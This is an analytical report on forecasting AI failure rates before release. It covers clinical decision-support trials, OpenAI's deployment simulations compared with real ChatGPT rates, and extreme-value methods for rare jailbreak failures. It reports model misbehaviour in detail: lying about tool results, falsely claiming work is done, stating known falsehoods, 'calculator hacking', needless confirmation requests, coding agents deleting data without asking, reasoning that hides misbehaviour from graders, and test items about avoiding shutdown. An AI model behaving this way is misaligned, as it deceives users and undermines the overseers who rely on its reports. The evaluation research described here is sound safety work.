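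The software still classed 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for human graders. For patients over 60, the software's rate was 32.5%. A forecast from the 2019 test would have been about right for the photographs the software accepted, but it would have missed the one patient in five who got no result, and reweighting could not have supplied those missing cases.

### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

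Medical training doesn't guarantee that people will use AI well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had better results with AI Consult, an assistant based on GPT-4o. AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice. Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship.

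*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly chosen half of its clinicians to use AI Consult. Then 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

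These error rates depend heavily on the graders. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than they would have by chance. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which could make the same care look better to the graders. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The tool had a much smaller effect in its first month, when treatment errors were only 4.3% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. Clinicians who could see the red alerts left nearly as many unresolved as colleagues who couldn't. The tool also became slow because so many clinicians were using it at once, a problem Penda had not seen in its pre-release tests. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group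 without access. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so testing the model alone would have revealed little of this improvement.

A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, which is consistent with a modest benefit or none. The trial covered a single private network with fairly high standards, and two weeks may have been too short for some benefits to appear.

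Expert reviewers did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home an infant with a heart defect. Such cases are probably too rare to noticeably affect the results of a trial this size. The two studies also measured different kinds of failure, though they used nearly the same tool in mostly the same clinics. Doctors reading the records in one study found treatment errors in about half of visits, while only about 2% of patients in the other had a treatment failure.

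The experts in the trial judged 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and partly followed another 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Penda did not add incentives for using the tool during this trial.

The same sample helps check an earlier safety audit, in which Penda reviewed 100 outputs from the first version of AI Consult. Penda found none unsafe among the 99 it could rate, which puts the 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate at about 3%. In the trial, 4.2% of the red alerts were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The comparison is rough because the trial used a newer version, different reviewers and only the most serious alerts.

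### Which way the error runs

A little arithmetic shows why a solo score can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Suppose a model's output is wrong with probability e. Its user corrects a share c of the wrong outputs and fails to act on a share r of the right ones. Then:

failure rate in use = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

The failure rate when people use a model can be higher or lower than when the model is tested alone. For example, if a model is wrong 5% of the time and a user corrects half of its mistakes but ignores 1% of its correct outputs, the failure rate in use is about 3.5%. If the user ignores 20% of the correct outputs instead, the failure rate is 21.5%.

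This model gives 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the user has many more chances to ignore a correct output than to catch a mistake. Ignoring just 2.7% of the correct outputs cancels out the benefit of catching half of the mistakes. A more accurate model leaves even fewer mistakes to catch. Solo scores could therefore become more misleading as models improve, unless people also become more willing to accept correct outputs.

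Users can also raise the error rate e itself by supplying worse inputs than the test did. In the Oxford trial, the error rate for naming a relevant condition rose from about 5% to about 31% when users supplied the inputs.

People sometimes catch a model's mistakes, and Bean and colleagues saw a few users redirect the conversation after one. But in the Oxford trial and the two studies of doctors, people with AI never clearly outperformed the AI alone. Penda's studies can't show whether clinicians with AI did better than the AI alone, because they did not measure how well GPT-4o would have managed the same visits without a clinician. The direct comparisons so far suggest that the AI's solo scores are more often too high than too low as predictions of how well people will do with it, at least when the user has to describe the problem and decide what to do with the answer.

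## How close did OpenAI's pre-release forecasts come to ChatGPT's real failure rates?

People in the Oxford trial got worse results than the chatbots did alone, partly because they left out details that the testers had supplied. A developer can partly avoid this problem by testing a new model on messages that users have already sent. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues compared the method's forecasts with the failure rates they measured in ChatGPT after release.

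Three of them had described an earlier version in December 2025, in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests, credits the company's earlier research with predicting whether failure rates would rise very sharply. The 2026 paper tries to predict the rates themselves, which is harder.

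### Replaying real conversations

Suppose OpenAI plans to replace one ChatGPT model with another. The simulation has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
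4. The researchers settle the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and stop editing them. A grader, which is another language model, checks every response. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of the new model's real responses.

This is an operational test of the kind Musa recommended, and the sampled conversations serve as the operational profile. These conversations also look much less like a test to the new model than standard evaluations do.

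The simulation stops after one response from the new model, so it doesn't show how the user would have replied or what they would have done with the answer. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues let the simulated conversations run for several turns but saw no meaningful improvement in the estimates. The rates they report are per response, not per conversation.

The data come from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

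The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, coding sessions, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. Some people presumably turn off data sharing because they discuss sensitive subjects, so failure rates in the missing conversations could be quite different.

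The grader looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. For these, the grader also read the model's reasoning, which can contradict the answer the model gave.

Williams and colleagues finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only after the real rates were available.

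### Did each failure become more or less common?

OpenAI already had another way to anticipate changes in failure rates. Its system cards report how each model responds to Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Because the test is designed to find faults, its scores are very different from failure rates in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 produced prohibited harassment in response to 29.4% of the relevant Challenging Prompts, but in only about 0.07% of its ordinary responses. A change in the score could still indicate whether harassment will become more or less common.

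Nine of the prohibited-content categories had hard-prompt scores, which gives 27 comparisons across three model changes (GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.1 to 5.2, and 5.2 to 5.4).

| Change in the real failure rate | Simulation predicted the direction | Hard prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| By less than that | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| **All changes** | **20 of 27** | **16 of 27** |

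Neither method did much better than a coin toss on the small changes, but this matters little because some of those changes were tiny. For example, the rate of violent content rose from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Much of the simulation's lead on the large changes comes from one category, extremism. No model produced extremist content in response to the hard prompts, so the prompts predicted no change in any of the three releases, and each of these ties counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 on large changes and the hard prompts score 7 of 10. On all changes, the simulation scores 17 of 24 and the hard prompts score 16 of 24. The ties reflect a weakness of the hard prompts, because a test that every model passes can't detect a change. But the scores without extremism are weak evidence that simulation is better for categories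 in which the hard prompts still catch failures.

For GPT-5.4, the only release with forecasts fixed in advance, both methods were right about 7 of the 9 categories. The simulation was right about all four large changes, and the hard prompts were right about two of them.

Even when the simulation predicted the direction of a change correctly, it could misjudge the size. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from 12 to 20 per 100,000 responses, while the real rate rose from 11 to 38. Among the large changes, the simulation got the direction wrong only once, for sexual content in GPT-5.2. It forecast a fall from 56 to 38, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

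### How close were the rates?

Across all 20 categories and three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. Williams and colleagues calculated this on a logarithmic scale, so a twofold error counts equally for rare and common failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

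These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some failures are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's failure rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses, and anyone who knew the previous model's rates could have guessed which failures would be common and which rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

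The simulation is therefore useful only if it predicts changes better than assuming nothing will change. It was clearly better for some failures and much worse for others.

| Failures per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
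| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating facts the model knows are false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

A model lies about tools when it misreports what a tool such as web search returned, or invents a result and attributes it to the tool. OpenAI used a simulation to forecast that these lies would be three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, and they were. At GPT-5.2's rate, ten million responses would include 6,500 such lies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was about 19,800, and its real rate works out to about 20,700. The forecast was very accurate, and OpenAI would want to know about such an increase before release.

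Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast that it would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Chance can't explain the error, because the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged responses in 200,000, and the real rate corresponds to about 70.

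### The test against no change

To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed result. If p is the forecast rate and the grader flags K of N real responses, the score is:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 gives a very low probability to a real rate of 35, so it gets a bad score. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

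The team then tested how easily chance could have produced this result. If the two methods were equally good, the difference between them in each category could just as easily have favoured the other method. The team therefore reversed the differences in every possible combination of categories and counted how often the simulation did at least as well as it actually had. It did so in 66% of combinations (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that simulation beats the no-change forecast.

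The test has little power with only 20 categories, and a few common failures dominate the average. The poor forecast for false facts hurt the simulation's average slightly more than the excellent forecast for lying about tools helped it. The simulation would have had the better average if the false-facts category were removed, but would have been far behind if lying about tools were removed instead. The forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of 3.5, but that hardly affected the average because such content is rare. A developer who cares most about rare, serious failures might prefer a different score.

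Williams and colleagues put more weight on the categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of those 11 categories and in 3 of the other 9. Large changes do matter most, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them. Singling out those categories also favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them.

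Before release, a developer can see where the simulation forecasts a large change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. According to the published rates, the simulation was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate in four of these categories, and the no-change forecast was closer in the other four. On this record, a forecast of a large change is a good reason to investigate but isn't reliable enough to settle whether to release the model.

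### How the forecasts changed after registration

Researchers often register their predictions publicly before they see the results, so that they can't adjust them to fit. OpenAI pre-registered its GPT-5.4 predictions, but the team registered two sets and later corrected some of the figures used to judge them. Williams and colleagues report the results for each version.

| Version | Better than no change | Better than hard prompts |
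|---|---|---|
| March 6, described as before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, after release but before seeing the real rates | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Between March and April, the team made the simulation more realistic and replaced its forecasts. It kept the same categories, scoring rule and tests, and nobody on the team looked at the real rates until April 21. The April forecasts are therefore a fair blind test of the method, but OpenAI couldn't have used them to decide whether to release GPT-5.4. The March forecasts are closer to ones it could have used, and they didn't convincingly beat either alternative.

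After seeing the real rates, the team found two mistakes. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate for false facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. This made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was, since GPT-5.4's rate turned out to be 322. The other was in the calculation that turned hard-prompt scores into estimated failure rates, and fixing it improved those estimates.

Both corrections weakened the case for simulation, so there is no sign that Williams and colleagues chose them to favor it. But because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they say the final result against hard prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05.

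The hard prompts were also a fairly weak baseline. For each category, the team estimated the failure rate from the hard-prompt score by fitting a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the results of the three previous models. A line fitted to three points can easily be wrong. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

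### Why the forecasts were wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs, or because people's conversations change after release. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again after its release, using real conversations with it. If the simulated rate still differed from the real one, the difference came from the test environment. The difference between the simulated rates on conversations with GPT-5.4 and on conversations with GPT-5.2 showed how much the change in conversations affected the forecast.

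The two errors can partly cancel each other. Suppose a failure really occurs in 100 of every 100,000 responses. The simulation gives a rate of 50 per 100,000 when it uses the new model's conversations and 80 when it uses the old model's. The simulated environment makes the estimate too low by a factor of 2, but the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.6, so the final forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.25.

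For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the tests generated responses with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own test software, but it can't stop users from changing what they ask. However, the explanation came after the errors were known, and only new forecasts can show whether the fix worked.

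Some errors of this kind affect the old and new models equally, so comparing two simulations can remove them. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. If OpenAI had applied the small simulated change to GPT-5.2's real rate, it would have forecast about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the real rate than 36.5. The same adjustment would have made some other forecasts worse, including the one for sexual content.

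The four models in the study belong to one series, and Williams and colleagues warn that the results don't show how well the method would work if a model's abilities jumped suddenly.

### Rates that move between releases

The real failure rate also changes from week to week. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for the three earlier models and found that, in a typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did between one model and the next. A change of model made more difference only in the categories with the biggest swings. OpenAI sometimes changes a model's standing instructions after release, so some of the weekly variation may come from the company rather than from users.

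For GPT-5.4, the real failure rate is an average over two weeks, from March 12 to March 26, 2026. A forecast that was accurate for those weeks might have been less accurate in May. The conversations used to make the forecast came from December and January, so even the newest were nearly six weeks old when the measurement began. The team chose a long period to smooth out seasonal effects, but now thinks the most recent conversations might have been better.

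### What a match doesn't rule out

The same grader produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so its mistakes could affect both without showing up in the comparison. Williams and colleagues used graders OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but they acknowledge the graders may be imperfect.

The audit for new kinds of failure has a similar limit. It found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and the team concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 responses. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 responses, and almost certainly at least ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit catches every kind of failure that appears at least ten times. The only known evidence for that assumption is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if OpenAI had run it then. But calculator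 hacking was GPT-5.1's most common misbehaviour, so catching it wasn't a difficult test.

OpenAI developed the method, made the forecasts, ran the graders and reported the results. The company published its unfavourable results in detail, which makes the study more credible, but outsiders can't repeat it because the conversations are private.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

A chatbot's answer usually changes nothing outside the conversation, but a coding agent may edit files, delete data or send information over a network, and one task can involve hundreds of such actions. OpenAI can't safely let an unreleased model repeat those tasks on live systems, because the harm it wants to forecast could happen during the test.

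Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issued a command, the simulator wrote a plausible result. It could use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past commands and their results. It also had read-only access to network services. The team tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

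To check how realistic the simulations were, the team showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A realistic ending doesn't guarantee an accurate failure rate, and a weak judge is easy to fool. To make the judge harder to fool, OpenAI improved it and the simulator in turn over eight rounds. As a more direct check, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on the model's own sessions and compared the simulated misbehaviour rates with the real ones. It reports that the rates agreed, though only just within the margin of error. This tests the simulated environment, but not whether the method can forecast a new model's misbehaviour rates.

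OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) comes closer to a real forecast. A simulation of coding work inside OpenAI indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI staff began using the model, monitoring showed increases "of similar magnitude". The card's text gives no rates for either increase, so readers can't judge how closely they matched. Some of the test sessions also came from employees' use of a nearly finished version of the same model, which should make forecasting easier than for a model nobody had used.

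### Public conversations instead of private ones

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample ChatGPT's recent conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with ChatGPT's real failure rates.

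Forecasts from WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years out of date, but it may not hold for other companies' models, because WildChat's users were talking to older versions of ChatGPT.

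Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of failure. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If a WildChat simulation gave 10 failures per 100,000 responses, the real rate could be from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Forecasts this imprecise can separate common failures from rare ones, but they can't show whether a model meets a strict limit on its failure rate.

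WildChat did worst on six kinds of failure, including lying about tools, that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, but they also report an average error of only 3.6 for a group of eight categories that includes all six. The two figures must come from different ways of averaging, so 37 is hard to interpret. The weakness makes sense because about two thirds of WildChat's conversations have no more than two user messages, and hardly any involve the kind of work people now give to AI agents.

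Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for one of them, presenting uncertain information as certain.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, ranked the 11 models that both tests covered in almost the same order. This agreement doesn't show that either test predicts failure rates in use. Checking that would require the other companies to measure the same failures in their own users' conversations and publish the results.

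### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

In a forum post about the study, Williams and colleagues write that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI published forecasts for its next ChatGPT model, GPT-5.5, in April 2026, warning that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. It did not score those forecasts in its next system card. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates infeasible, and it promised to prioritize such comparisons in future.

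In its April system card, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would produce prohibited harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 responses. In its July card, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its simulations showed no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore come from changes in the conversations or the measurement method rather than the new model.

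The July forecasts compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which makes them more cautious in one respect. They predict 40% more prohibited sexual content, about 40% fewer harmful responses on mental health and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It didn't adjust for the number of categories, so one in ten categories with no real change could appear to have changed.

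The July simulation also found no calculator hacking. The simulation of GPT-5.4 had found almost none, and that was its worst error. OpenAI has since improved the simulation. When it ran GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar failures. But several errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance, so the new forecast for calculator hacking still needs to be checked against real use.

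OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, describes a different kind of test that seems to have given a false alarm. In conversations with simulated users who tried to provoke unsafe answers about self-harm, the share of unsafe responses rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with the updated Sol. A trial with real users showed no increase, and OpenAI said it would investigate the difference. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the model may have become worse in situations that are rare in ordinary use.

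OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a forecast for coding work inside the company. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader identified misbehaviour by reading each model's reasoning, but in other tests in the same card, Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that the grader no longer detects.

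## Can failures too rare to appear in tests be forecast?

OpenAI's simulations can measure a failure only if it turns up in the sampled conversations, and some serious failures are much too rare for that. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt. If users then send ten billion prompts, about 100 will be of this kind.

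A test with no failures would reveal little about those 100, because it would put the 95% upper limit at about 30,000 failures in ten billion uses. To get a more precise estimate, the developer needs either far more tests or some way to learn about failures that haven't happened yet.

### How much testing would be enough

For decades, engineers who build flight-control software have faced the same problem of forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests. An often-quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

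In the same year, NASA's Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is:

10 hours ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years

Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

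Growth curves like the ones Tandem used don't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took a program whose chance of failing on each input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how confident an observer should be after a long run without failures. Suppose the observer starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing. If the failure rate is constant:

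chance of another t hours without a failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%, but the chance of another million is only 0.1%. Reaching a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure would first take a billion hours without one.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody starts from such ignorance, since engineers know something about how their software was developed. But if the tests are short, nearly all the confidence has to come from this prior knowledge. In one of their examples, an observer wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. Even if the
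system passes the test without a failure, the observer can reach 50% only by having put the chance at about 46% beforehand.

That prior confidence also needs evidence, such as the developer's record. If all n of a team's earlier products met the requirement, and the team had no other reason for confidence, the next one has an estimated (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting it. After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new product falls short. This estimate assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a language model with new abilities.

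Another source is redundancy. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 uses, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 10,000, multiplying the two rates gives one failure in 100 million uses. The multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote several versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. A chatbot and its filter could also share a weakness, for example if both misread a request written in an unusual language.

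Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did this by forbidding engineers to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

Chatbots can be tested faster than flight software because a developer can run many copies of a language model in parallel. Butler and Finelli note that testing is feasible for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day, testing ten a second cuts the million-year wait to 1.3 years. A few hundred million tests of a language model would similarly be expensive but not impossible.

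Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap simulation has made very long tests feasible, and that the bigger doubt may now be whether the test equipment and the check on each output can be trusted. A grader does this check for a language model. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million tests without a failure. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 100,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms during those tests, and someone would have to check them all.

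### Extending a line from the riskiest prompts

A test that records only whether each answer was safe throws away useful information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the next try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the probability of a harmful answer to measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. Their method has five steps:

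1. Take a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate the probability p that each prompt produces the failure, either by generating many answers or by calculating it from the model's own word probabilities.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, and fit a straight line. The highest score in 1,000 counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 score, the second highest as one in 500, and so on.
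5. Extend the line to rarer prompts, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose the line passes through two points. The one-in-100 prompt, meaning the prompt that only 1% of prompts exceed in risk, produces the failure 1% of the time. The one-in-1,000 prompt produces it 3% of the time. With natural logarithms, the rest of the line follows:

| How rare the prompt is | −log p | Score | Probability of failure |
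|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| One in 1,000 | 3.51 | −1.25 | 3% |
| One in 10,000 | 2.67 | −0.98 | about 7% (forecast) |
| One in 100,000 | 2.03 | −0.71 | about 13% (forecast) |

The score rises by 0.27 each time the prompts become ten times rarer, so −log p shrinks by 24%. The double logarithm keeps the forecast between 0% and 100% however far the line extends.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate things like the worst flood in a century, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of curves. In the Gumbel family, the share of prompts above a given score shrinks exponentially as the score rises, which gives a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues offer only a loose argument for why language models should belong to this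 family, so the main evidence for the method is how well it works.

The probability for the riskiest prompt is not a failure rate. In the example, prompts at least as risky as the one-in-100,000 prompt fail 13% of the time or more, but they come up so seldom that they would add only one or two failures per million uses. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one failure in n uses:

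chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the failure, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

### How accurate the line was

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its refusals removed wrote 100,000 prompts designed to get the information out of a model. In most of the experiments, a failure meant that the model produced one particular sentence containing part of the answer, because the researchers could calculate that sentence's probability without generating any text. They fitted lines to samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked the forecasts against much larger samples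 from the same collection.

For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each sample, not just the highest ten. The table gives their average errors as factors, converted from the logarithmic scale they used.

| Forecast | Typical error with the line | Typical error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest prompt | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
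| Chance of at least one failure | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The line was clearly better than the bell curve, but its average error, a factor of 47, is large. The errors also varied widely. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes, 72% were. If the 72% figure and the average error were calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer with only the forecast couldn't tell which group it belonged to.

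The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time with the line and 72% of the time with the bell curve.

Defining failure as a single sentence is narrow, since a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted any answer that contained a key term. Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were off by 17 percentage points on average, or a factor of about 1.5. The factor may be smaller partly because the probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

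They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as avoiding being shut down. They varied the model's standing instructions and forecast how many sets of instructions would make it prefer that answer. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

None of these experiments compared a forecast with failures after a real release. The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same collection, which was at most about a thousand times larger than the test sample. Forecasting failures across ten billion uses from a million tests would mean extending the line by a factor of 10,000, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

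### When the test misses a rare kind of prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' chatbot conversations. They measured how likely each prompt was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word, and tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for every model.

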